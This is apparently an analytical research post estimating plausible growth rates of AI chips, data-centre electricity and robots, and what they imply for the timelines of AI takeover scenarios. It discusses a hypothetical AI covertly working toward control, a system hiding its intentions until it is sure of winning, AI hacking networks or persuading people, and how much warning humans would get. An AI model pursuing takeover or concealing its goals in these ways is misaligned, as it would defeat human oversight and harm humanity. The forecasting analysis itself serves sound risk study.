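# Plausible rates of technological progress in AI takeover scenarios

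## What takeover scenarios assume about the physical world

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's wishes. An AI takeover scenario is a fictional account or a forecast of how that could happen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the usual reasoning: AI systems that can outsmart people may have goals that conflict with human interests, may prefer a world they control, and may then disempower the people who try to control them.

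AI systems run on hardware, and people do most of the work of making the chips, running the power stations and repairing both. An AI system that loses human cooperation, or ends it, needs another workforce. A takeover scenario therefore usually assumes a construction schedule, even when its author doesn't state it.

In a hypothetical scenario, an AI system becomes as good at research as the staff of the company that built it in January 2028, and starts working covertly towards control. By the end of 2030, it runs the world without human labour. For that, it needs ten times its original computing power, the electricity to run it, factories that make robots, and, say, 100 million robots to work the mines, power stations and chip plants.

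| Step | Assumption | Date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Tenfold growth at 2.25x a year | November 2030 |
| Electricity | Power stations ordered in January 2028, two years to build | January 2030 |
| Factories | Robot factories begun in January 2028, two years to build | January 2030 |
| Robots | 100,000 in January 2030, doubling every year | About January 2040 |

The chips and electricity are available in time, but the robots are available nine years too late. Keeping the ending in December 2030 requires assuming that the number of robots doubles about every five weeks.

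### Growth factors and doubling times

Forecasters state growth either as a factor per year or as a doubling time. A quantity that grows by a factor *g* each year is *g*^*t* times as large after *t* years. Setting *g*^*t* equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives a doubling time of ln 2 / ln *g* years.

Three growth factors from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, serve as worked cases:

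- The performance of a chip of a given size grows 1.35x a year. The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.300, or 2.3 years.
- The quantity of AI chips that manufacturers produce grows 1.65x a year, which gives 0.693 / 0.501 = 1.38 years, or 17 months.
- The world's total stock of AI computing power grows 2.25x a year: 0.693 / 0.811 = 0.85 years, or 10 months.

Growth factors multiply, so annual factors of 1.35 and 1.65 combine to give 2.23, which Dean rounds up to 2.25. At an annual growth factor of *g*, growing *N*-fold takes ln *N* / ln *g* years, so tenfold growth takes 2.8 years at 2.25x and 7.7 years at 1.35x.

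A quantity with a doubling time of *T* years grows by a factor of 2^(1/*T*) each year. Doubling every year therefore multiplies a quantity by 2 in a year, while doubling every month multiplies it by 4,096, a much larger difference than intuition tends to suggest.

AI chips differ widely, so forecasters measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a chip widely used in 2024. Dean converts chips by their total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation; the H100 scores about 15,800. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, instead counts 8-bit operations in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and an H100 performs 1,979 trillion of these a second. The two definitions agree, since 1,979 × 8 is about 15,800. On this scale, Amazon's Trainium2 chip counts as about two-thirds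 of an H100e and Nvidia's newer GB200 as about two and a half.

The H100e unit counts only arithmetic. It is a good guide to how fast a group of chips can train a model, but a rougher one to how well they run it afterwards. Running a model also depends on how fast memory can supply the chips with data, so Dean uses memory bandwidth to measure it. The number of chips and their electricity use need not rise in proportion to H100e. In Dean's forecast, the stock measured in H100e grows 5.6-fold between 2025 and 2027, while its power demand grows about fourfold, because newer chips do more work per watt.

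### Stock, yearly production and lead time

Dean forecasts that chipmakers will produce 60 million H100e in 2027, bringing the total stock to 100 million by the end of the year. Most of the stock would then be less than a year old, which follows from such fast growth. When production grows by a steady factor *g* each year and old chips stay in use, the latest year's output makes up 1 − 1/*g* of the stock. That share is 56% at 2.25x a year, but only 26% at 1.35x.

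If chip factories stopped expanding, the stock of computing power would grow more slowly, but it would keep growing long afterward. For example, if factories kept producing 60 million H100e a year after 2027, the stock would still reach 160 million at the end of 2028 and 220 million a year later. Its annual growth would slow from 2.5x in 2027 to 1.6x in 2028 and 1.4x in 2029.

Measured growth in 2025 exceeded Dean's forecast. He expected the stock to grow 2.1-fold that year and production 2.2-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, the stock tripled and newly installed computing power was 2.7 times that of 2024. Epoch AI cautions that the record is too short for a stable trend.

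Lead time is the delay between ordering something and its first output. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a lead time of one to three years for new power stations and high-technology factories, excluding permit delays. They cite Tesla's Shanghai car factory, which took ten months, as an example of the fast extreme. Chips that already exist can be put to use much sooner. Epoch AI assumes they start running between six weeks and six months after Nvidia records the sale.

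Lead times limit how quickly production can double, and so does the share of output that goes back into expansion. In a toy case from MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated factories can build an equal number of new factories in two years, and three-quarters of them do so while the rest make other goods. The stock then grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles in 2 × ln 2 / ln 1.75, or about 2.5 years. If only a quarter of the factories built more factories, the doubling time would be just over six years, even though each factory could build just as fast.

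Builders can shorten lead times by converting existing plants. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on AI 2027, gives the best-known example in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). During the Second World War, the American government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later the factory was producing a bomber an hour. Ford could draw on its existing capacity to build and staff factories. Once spare or convertible capacity runs out, growth has to wait for new construction.

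### The intelligence explosion and the industrial explosion

Two kinds of rapid growth appear in these scenarios, and popular accounts often treat them as one. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth of AI capability driven by AI doing AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, arguing that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. An industrial explosion is rapid growth of physical production driven by automated factories and robots that build more of themselves.

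Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, divide the growth of AI into feedback loops and describe the delay in each. When AI improves software, the main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months. When AI designs better chips, manufacturers need many months to start making them and build up a stock. When robots build more chip factories, each round of the loop takes years. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the time each round takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

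Tamay Besiroglu, formerly of Epoch AI, objected to the term "intelligence explosion" on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, comparing it to calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion". In this comparison, intelligence is one of many inputs that have to grow together. That is a fair objection to anyone who assumes that a fast software feedback loop would by itself speed up the rest of the economy.

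The distinction between the two explosions answers part of that objection. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect the industrial one to begin later. Mental tasks, and AI research tasks in particular, cover a narrower range than physical ones. Documents and meeting notes record how people do mental tasks, while data on physical work is expensive to gather. Software also avoids many of the frictions of the physical world.

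They also expect it to run more slowly at first, for two reasons. The weaker one is that robots may be improving more slowly than AI. AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, compared with a guess of one to four years for robots. These ranges overlap, and the robot figure relies on Goldman Sachs estimates that changed from cost declines of 15–20% a year to 40% a year. The stronger reason is that robots take longer to copy. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as it has trained one, but it would need years to manufacture millions of humanoid robots after perfecting the design.

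The start would probably be gradual too. In Davidson and Hadshar's account, AI systems first direct human workers, and then robots replace those workers. Very small machines might build things at the scale of atoms, but only much later. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect people to help build the first capable robots.

The industrial loop can be strong despite its slower start. If twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, growth can sustain itself without any new ideas, whereas software research may run into diminishing returns. Davidson and colleagues accordingly put the chance that the loop could keep accelerating by itself at about 50% for software and about 80% for chip production, setting aside regulation and conflict. Most estimates of the industrial economy's early doubling time fall between one year and a few years, much longer than the five weeks in the invented example.

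### Two bottlenecks

People who doubt that any of this could happen quickly tend to have one of two obstacles in mind, which Alexander distinguishes. The first is bottlenecks on AI progress itself, such as the supply of computing power, which would keep AI systems from improving too quickly. The second is bottlenecks on automating the economy, such as the time it takes to build factories and the rules that govern them, which would keep even very capable systems from changing the physical world quickly. If both hold, AI becomes a little more capable, automates a little more of the economy (including chip factories), and uses the extra output to become a little more capable again. Alexander estimates that this repeated process would take decades.

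AI 2027 rejects the claim that a shortage of chips will hold back AI progress, because it expects better algorithms to substitute for extra chips. Sceptics reply that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also need chips. Alexander concedes that this objection is directionally correct, but responds with a list of ways to speed up research with fixed computing power and a survey in which AI researchers mostly expected AI helpers to make them "somewhat faster". This is thin support for a leap to superintelligence in about a year, and the argument depends mostly on the assumption that small gains compound.

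If the leap happens anyway, the bottleneck on automation is still fully in place, but AI systems in data centres, far more capable than any person, are now working on it. The world's factories, mines and power grids are the same as the year before. Alexander argues that forecasters should model this situation rather than one in which slightly better AI automates a slightly better economy.

Part of the bottleneck on automation is legal and social. In *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, Eli Dourado recalls that he once dismissed online video, which went on to succeed but added little to economic growth. A commentary on his essay concludes that the largest sectors of the economy face limits that better technology alone cannot remove. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that competition would weaken these limits, since a single country that waived its permit rules could soon hold most of the world's industry.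 That is plausible for permits, but their estimate of one to three years to build a factory or a power station already excludes time spent on permits, so a government that abolished every rule would still face that delay.

### Warning time and the routes to takeover

Davidson and Hadshar argue that these rates matter because many routes to takeover involve AI systems controlling new physical infrastructure, so a takeover could come sooner if construction is faster. Faster construction also means less warning. If people become alarmed when the robot workforce reaches 1% of the size a takeover would need, between six and seven doublings remain. Those would take about 13 years if the workforce doubles every two years, under seven years if it doubles every year, and less than seven months if it doubles every month.

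The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI to be lethal by default, rejects the idea that governments would have time to respond once such a system was in use. In MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, the system hides its intentions until it is confident of winning, and acquires more hardware along the way. The hardware is harder to hide than the intentions, because millions of robots and gigawatts of new power supply have suppliers, sites and electricity connections that outsiders can count. But outsiders could not tell from those counts what the hardware was for. Alexander expects investors and governments to hand over money and factories willingly, for profit and national advantage, in which case the build-up would be in plain view and would look like ordinary economic growth.

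Some routes to takeover require little construction. Using the chips it already has, an AI system could break into computer networks or persuade people to support it. It might gain great power this way while people still ran the power stations, but it would depend on those people. Killing or permanently excluding them requires self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. Alexander likewise argues that hostile systems would need their own industrial base before they could do without humanity and keep their electricity supply.

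Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long that dependence would last. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra considers self-sufficient AI nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never arrive. The period in which AI systems could seize power but still need human workers will be short if Cotra is right, and may never end if Lee is right.

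## How fast the supply of AI chips can grow

The computing power that chipmakers add each year depends on how much work a chip of a given size can do and how much chip area they produce. At Dean's growth factors for the two, 1.35x and 1.65x a year, the world's stock of AI computing power grows from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to about 100 million at the end of 2027.

| Dean's forecast | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
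|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per unit of chip area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area produced (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Computing power produced (millions of H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at the end of the year (millions of H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

The third row is the product of the first two. In 2027, for example, 25 million H100-sized chips at 2.4 times the H100's performance equal 60 million H100e.

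### Chip efficiency

The factor of 1.35x comes from a historical trend that Epoch AI measured, and Dean checks it against Nvidia's plans. The H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. He expects the standard chip of 2027, Nvidia's Rubin, to perform 6 × 10^15. That is a sixfold gain in three years, but Rubin has about 2.4 times the H100's area. Larger chips use more of a factory's silicon, so Dean counts the extra area as growth in production. Dividing 6 by 2.4 leaves a gain of 2.5x for the same area, or 1.36x a year.

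Most of this gain comes from a new process node, a generation of chip-making technology. Newer nodes generally fit more transistors into the same area. The H100 and its successor, Blackwell, use the same class of node at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced chip manufacturing, so Blackwell's gain of about 1.25x per unit of area came from other improvements. Rubin moves to TSMC's next node, N3, which Dean expects to contribute 1.7x, with another 1.1x from smaller changes. Together, these multiply to 2.3x over three years, which is slightly less than 2.5x but still 1.33x a year. The gains arrive unevenly, so the average is a poor guide to any single year.

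AI 2027 describes AI systems that design chips, but this barely affects its chip forecast. Dean expects AI companies to direct most of their automated research elsewhere, so he raises the average performance of chips produced in 2027 only from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's. Without that adjustment, he would forecast 2027 production of 55 million H100 equivalents instead of 60 million. A reader who rejects the rest of AI 2027 can therefore still accept most of its chip forecast.

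### Wafers, packaging and memory

To make an AI chip, a manufacturer prints circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer, cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, and joins one or more dies to memory. The scarcest of three inputs (wafers, joining capacity and memory) limits how many chips manufacturers can make.

Wafers were plentiful when AI demand took off. Dean estimates that TSMC produced 2.5 million wafers on its two most advanced families of nodes in 2023, enough for 70 million H100-sized chips at 28 working chips per wafer. AI accounted for about 2 million, or 3%. Some production lines reportedly ran at only 70% of capacity. AI chipmakers could therefore increase output for years by taking a larger share of existing wafer production.

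Advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory dies, had much less room. TSMC's method, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), places the processor die and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between them. TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024, then announced plans to expand it 1.6-fold a year through 2026.

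High-bandwidth memory consists of ordinary memory chips stacked and wired together. The Korean company SK Hynix makes about 60% of it, and Micron and Samsung are catching up. Production lines for this memory grew 2.5x in 2024, and SK Hynix projected that demand would grow 1.6x a year after that.

Dean expects both industries to beat those plans and double their capacity each year. He then divides by 1.2 because each new generation is harder to make. Memory makers are moving from stacks of 8 chips to stacks of 12 and 16, and packaging is moving towards stacking dies. Manufacturers lose output when more units fail or when they stop a line to convert it. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives 1.67, which he rounds to 1.65.

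Both the doubling and the deduction are judgements, and the result is sensitive to them:

| Assumption about packaging and memory | Growth in chip area | Growth in computing power | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced growth of 1.6x, less the deduction | 1.33x | 1.8x | 14 months |
| Capacity doubles, less the deduction (Dean) | 1.65x | 2.2x | 10 months |
| Capacity doubles, with no deduction | 2x | 2.7x | 8 months |

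Later data support treating packaging and memory as the main limits. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Dean's figures imply a similar share of wafers. If TSMC's capacity grew 15% a year after 2023, as he assumes, the 9 million H100-sized chips he forecast for 2025 would have used about 10% of it.

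The scarcest input has probably changed since he wrote. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025, memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. This is consistent with a growing memory shortage, but it may also be because newer chips carry more memory. Blackwell has 192 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H100.

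Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes all three inputs, including wafers, as having been in tight supply since 2023. Wafers can be in tight supply even though AI uses a small share of them, if makers of phones and computers want the rest. AI companies can get more wafers, but they have to outbid other customers.

### Measured growth in 2025 and 2026

Dean forecast a stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then. Some of those chips were not yet installed, so the stock in operation was about 16 million if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, so Dean's forecast of the stock's size was as accurate as anyone can currently check.

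Dean's growth forecast was better than it looks. He predicted 2.1x and Epoch AI measured 3x, but they started from different totals. By Epoch AI's count, the stock tripled to 20 million H100e, so it must have started the year at under 7 million, while Dean started from 8.5 million. He assumed that 2 million existed before 2023 and that manufacturers added another 2 million that year. Epoch AI's quarterly figures begin in 2022 and add up to 1.3 million for 2023. The two sources nearly agree about Nvidia's chips in 2023 (1.1 million against 1.2 million), so most of the gap comes from other companies' chips and from older ones. Leaving these out of the starting stock makes growth look faster.

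Comparing yearly production avoids this problem. Epoch AI's totals imply that chipmakers sold about 13 million H100e in 2025, while Dean expected 11 million. Nvidia's own disclosures, recorded in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, offer a partial check. By October 2025, the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100e, those shipments total 11.5 million H100e, or about 70% of Epoch AI's estimate of all chipmakers' sales by then. That share is plausible given Nvidia's known lead.

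More recent figures show growth settling at a somewhat lower rate. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when the H100 first sold in large numbers, the rate was about 6x. Epoch AI's earlier estimate that total capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022 includes that surge, so it is too high for current growth.

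Dividing total growth of 2.5x a year by the 1.35x trend in chip efficiency gives growth of about 1.85x a year in chip area. This is between the 1.65x in Dean's forecast and the 2x he would have forecast without deducting for harder manufacturing. Either the deduction was too large or efficiency improved faster than its trend, but the totals aren't enough to determine which.

If additions kept growing 2.5x a year, the stock would reach about 53 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 100 million around September 2027, about four months earlier than forecast. Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth is already slowing, but considers it statistically insignificant. Any slowdown may only reflect a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin chips when its quarter ended in July 2026.

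Growth in a single quarter can overstate or understate the longer-term trend. Broadcom, which supplies Google's in-house AI chips, shipped 2 million H100e of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, double the second-quarter total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* attributes the doubling to a 65% rise in the number of chips and a shift to more powerful ones.

The same page reports a much larger difference between two measures of capacity. Over one year, the raw 8-bit computing power of the world's chips grew 2.6x, while their capacity to run AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6x. The second figure comes from an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. If the index is right, the number of AI agents that the world's chips can run has been growing considerably faster than the chip stock measured in H100e.

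Data on the largest AI supercomputers are weaker evidence for the forecast, though they seem to confirm it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems built since 2019. In the leading ones, both the number of chips and the performance of each chip grew about 1.6x a year, so total performance doubled every nine months. But a company can build a bigger supercomputer by buying a larger share of the world's chips, even if total production doesn't change. The dataset also covers only 10–20% of AI supercomputer capacity.

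Spending has run about a year ahead of Dean's forecast, which was $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and computing power per dollar grows by about 30% a year. Together, these rates imply that the amount of computing power bought grows about 2.2x a year (1.7 × 1.3), which is nearly the same as Dean's estimate based on factories.

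Manufacturing seems to be the tighter limit for now. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the early months of 2026, as one would expect if buyers wanted more chips than factories could make. Money could become the limit later. A trillion dollars is almost 1% of the world's yearly output, and capital spending already absorbs most of the operating profits of the companies paying for it. If spending grew 70% a year from 2026, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 8% of current world output. Epoch AI argues that once leading AI companies had absorbed most of the market, they could keep quadrupling their computing power every year only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

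### Wafer limits after 2027

After 2027, Dean expects the supply of wafers to cut growth in chip production from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year. If chip efficiency keeps growing at 1.35x a year, combined growth will be 1.25 × 1.35 = 1.69x a year. The doubling time will then be ln 2 / ln 1.69 = 1.32 years, or 16 months, up from 10 months.

These figures describe yearly production. The stock slows down more gradually:

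| End of year | Stock if growth stays at 2.25x (millions of H100e) | Stock if production grows 1.69x (millions of H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 100 |
| 2028 | 225 | 201 |
| 2029 | 506 | 372 |
| 2030 | 1,139 | 660 |
| 2031 | 2,563 | 1,147 |

In the previous section's hypothetical scenario, the AI system needed its computing power to grow tenfold between January 2028 and the end of 2030, and growth of 2.25x a year was just fast enough. If its computing power instead grew in step with the slower-growing stock in this table, it would miss that deadline and reach tenfold in about September 2031. The table assumes that old chips stay in service. Retiring every chip made before 2028 would lower the figure for 2031 by about 9%.

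Dean gives no calculation for the 1.25x figure, and judging by his other numbers, the slowdown could come later. If AI used 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, and if AI chip area kept growing 1.65x a year while wafer capacity grew 15% a year, AI's share would reach 25% in 2027, 50% in 2029 and 100% in late 2031. Chipmakers could therefore avoid the slowdown for several years after 2027, but only by displacing most of the phone and computer processors that use the same wafers.

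Other buyers would bid up the price of each additional wafer well before AI chips took all the wafer supply. Predicting a slowdown in 2028 is somewhat cautious, but one by about 2031 is hard to avoid unless manufacturers expand wafer capacity much faster than 15% a year.

### Why a chip factory takes three to five years

Faster expansion requires new factories, and a chip factory typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate one to three years for high-technology factories in general, but their estimate excludes permit delays.

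Much of the work of building a chip factory has to happen in order. Builders first put up a cleanroom, a large hall with almost no dust or vibration. Suppliers then install and calibrate the machines that print, etch and inspect the wafers. After that, engineers run test wafers and adjust the process until enough of the chips work. A larger construction crew can speed up the first stage but does little to shorten the last.

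The scarcest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuit patterns. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them, and it relies on a few specialised suppliers for mirrors and lasers. If several chipmakers expand at once, they wait in the same queue for these machines. Materials such as purified silicon and light-sensitive coatings have less effect on when a factory opens, but it can't run without them.

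A factory ordered in January 2028 would therefore produce its first chips between January 2031 and January 2033. An AI system that wanted more chips sooner would have to get them from existing factories, and it would have some room to do so:

- **Taking wafers from other products.** AI would be using a fifth to a quarter of advanced wafers in 2027, on the figures above, so production could rise four- or fivefold if it took them all. Packaging and memory would have to grow just as much. Their 2.5-fold expansion in 2024 shows that manufacturers can add these lines much faster than they can build new wafer factories.
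- **Wasting fewer chips.** Better engineering could raise the share of chips that work. If it cancelled the whole of Dean's deduction for harder manufacturing, growth would rise from about 2.25x to 2.7x a year.
- **Taking a larger share of the chips produced.** Dean expects the leading AI company's computing power to grow about 3.4x a year, because its share of the world's stock rises from 5% to as much as 20%. This source of growth runs out when the company has bought most of the available chips.

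Bengio and colleagues conclude that, if investment continues, chip shortages are unlikely to stop the largest AI models from growing at current rates before 2030. This conclusion relies on a few leading companies getting a growing share of the world's AI chips, so it could hold even if growth in the total supply slows.

AI might also speed up the construction of chip factories. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) argues that projections for 2030 could remain reasonably reliable even if human-level AI arrived in 2027, because the AI wouldn't immediately solve infrastructure and supply chain problems. This is convincing for new chip factories, whose builders would still have to wait for EUV machines. It is less convincing for the share of chips that work, which engineers can increase in existing factories without waiting for new equipment.

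### The Europe 2031 forecast

The Europe 2031 compute forecast, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's place in AI, builds on Dean's forecast and looks further ahead. It measures computing power by the electricity that AI data centres can draw. The group behind AI 2027 had estimated in 2025 that this would reach 435 gigawatts by 2030. Europe 2031 forecasts only about 370 gigawatts by 2031, which is still twelve times the 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. In this forecast, growth slows from about 2.2x a year to 1.25x by 2031, mainly because the supply of EUV machines is limited.

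The forecast includes a check on whether the machines could produce that many chips. It assumes about 700 EUV machines in 2031, based on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel. Between 2026 and 2031, EUV machines could in theory make enough chips for 780–870 gigawatts, or 390–430 gigawatts if half of their capacity went to AI. The forecast requires about 340 gigawatts of new chips in that period, so half would be enough, but with a margin of only 15–25%. Half is also a large share, given that AI used about 12% of advanced processor wafers in 2025.

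The energy efficiency of chips has improved about 1.26x a year, so annual growth of 1.25x in gigawatts corresponds to roughly 1.6x in H100e, which doubles the supply every 18 months. Dean's rate for the years after 2027 is 1.7x, which doubles it every 16 months. The two forecasts agree closely on how slow growth will become, but Dean expects the slowdown soon after 2027, while Europe 2031 forecasts a gradual decline until 2031. Their agreement is weak confirmation because Europe 2031 borrows heavily from Dean's forecast and from unpublished work by the same group.

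### Physical limits on chip efficiency

Chip efficiency can't improve forever, but the fundamental limit is very far away. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature.

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and draws up to 700 watts, so each operation takes about 3.5 × 10^-13 joules. If each operation had to erase a thousand bits, a generous allowance, the minimum energy per operation would be 2.9 × 10^-18 joules. The H100 uses about 120,000 times as much. Chips would take about 50 years to close that gap if their energy efficiency improved 1.26x a year, or about 17 years if AI systems could double it every year.

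Practical limits will arrive sooner, because transistors need much more than the minimum energy to switch reliably, and chips also use energy to move data along wires and to and from memory. Dean notes that gains of 1.35x a year are already becoming harder to achieve.

Heat is another constraint. Performance per unit of area has been growing by 35% a year and performance per watt by only 26%, so the heat from each square centimetre of chip rises by about 7% a year. At that rate it doubles in ten years. Manufacturers can improve cooling or spread the same computation over more silicon, which would use more of the scarce wafers.

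## How fast electricity and data centres can be added

A new AI chip can't be used until a data centre can power and cool it. The number of chips is growing faster than their energy efficiency, so forecasts of chip production imply rising electricity demand. Planners measure this demand in gigawatts (GW), and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power station.

### From chips to gigawatts

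The conversion multiplies the number of H100 equivalents (H100e) by the power each one needs. Dean allows 1,000 watts for an H100, more than the chip's own 700, because a data centre must also power the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. On the same basis, a Blackwell chip needs 1,700 watts and does the work of 2.5 H100s, so it uses 680 watts per H100e. A Rubin chip needs about 3,300 watts and does the work of six H100s, so it uses about 550 watts per H100e. These results are close to the averages he uses for 2026 and 2027.

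| Dean's forecast | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power per H100e (watts) | 1,300 | 1,000 | 750 | 700 | 550 |
| Stock at the end of the year (millions of H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Power for all AI data centres (GW) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

Multiplying 100 million H100e by 550 watts gives 55 GW, not Dean's 62 GW. Dean doesn't explain the difference, but his figures fit if each year's wattage applies only to the chips made that year. The chips already running at the end of 2026 would still need 29 GW a year later, and the 60 million H100e made in 2027 would add 33 GW at 550 watts each, for a total of 62 GW.

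The same method reproduces the earlier years if old chips are retired, as they are in his forecast after about four years. In 2026, for example, 25 million new H100e add 17.5 GW to the previous 15 GW. Retiring 3 million old ones at 1,300 watts each removes about 4 GW, which leaves 29 GW.

Estimates of the current total differ more than this. At 750 watts each, the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025 would need 15 GW, which matches Dean's forecast. The Europe 2031 forecast starts from 30 GW at the same date. For the same 20 million H100e, that would mean 1,500 watts each, more than Dean allows for any year.

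Dean expects the leading AI company to need about 10 GW by December 2027, and all AI data centres in the United States to need about 50 GW. In his forecast, total US generating capacity is about 1,350 GW by then, so AI's share would be less than 4%. Meeting the growth in AI demand looks harder, because US capacity grows by only 70 GW between early 2025 and the end of 2027. If the US share of AI stays constant, AI demand there grows by about 40 GW over the same period, which is more than half of the added capacity.

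### Capacity and consumption

Other forecasters estimate how much electricity data centres use in a year, in terawatt-hours (TWh). A data centre running at a constant 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh over the 8,760 hours of a year, so dividing a yearly total in TWh by 8.76 gives the average draw in gigawatts.

The research firm Gartner estimates that AI servers used 95 TWh in 2025 and will use 175 TWh in 2026 and 258 TWh in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026). The table converts these totals and compares them with Dean's.

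| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean: capacity required at the end of the year (GW) | 15 | 29 | 62 |
| Dean: average of the year's start and end (GW) | 12 | 22 | 46 |
| Gartner: average draw of AI servers (GW) | 11 | 20 | 29 |

A data centre needs enough capacity for its busiest moment but draws less than that for most of the year. Gartner puts the capacity of all data centres at 104 GW in 2025 and their consumption at 447 TWh, an average of 51 GW, or about half of capacity. Gartner's figure for AI servers also excludes cooling. Its 2026 total of 565 TWh consists of 175 TWh for AI servers, 195 TWh for conventional servers and 195 TWh for cooling.

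The close match in 2025 and 2026 is therefore partly luck. Growth rates are easier to compare, because any constant ratio between draw and capacity cancels out. From 2025 to 2027, Gartner's figure grows 2.7-fold, while Dean's yearly average grows 3.8-fold. Gartner allows for parts shortages and delayed or cancelled projects, whereas Dean works out how many chips factories can make and assumes they will be powered.

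The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects even slower growth. In April 2025, it projected that data centres of all kinds would use 945 TWh in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024. A year later, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* put consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030. The 2030 projection barely changed because worse shortages of power equipment and chips roughly offset a surge in spending on data centres.

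The IEA found that electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. It expects this use to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of only about 25% a year.

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* raises the 2030 projection slightly, to 1,000 TWh. The IEA also uses satellite images to track the largest sites, 93 purpose-built AI data centres whose capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 GW in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). These sites will have about 50 GW when completed. Many AI chips run elsewhere, so 17 GW is a minimum for the world total and is compatible with Dean's 29 GW for the end of the year.

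The forecasts differ most for 2030. According to TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*, the IEA estimates the capacity of the world's data centres at about 120 GW and expects another 120 GW by 2030, three-quarters of it for AI. That would bring the total to about 240 GW, including 90 GW of new capacity for AI. The Europe 2031 forecast is 370 GW for AI alone a year later.

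Even the IEA's high case is slower than that. The "Lift-Off" case in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* assumes faster AI adoption and fewer supply problems, and in it data centres use about 1,700 TWh in 2035. If they keep using a little under half of their capacity, they would need about 400 GW of capacity.

### How long each part takes

A developer can order a building, turbines and transformers at the same time, so a project takes as long as its slowest part, which is rarely the building. The IEA estimates that a data centre can be running within two to three years, while the power system around it needs more planning and takes longer to build.

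Gas turbines have become hard to get. Orders rose 70% in 2025, and few companies make the large ones. A buyer that year could typically expect to wait three to five years for delivery, and sometimes longer. Manufacturers can expand, but turbine parts are also in short supply.

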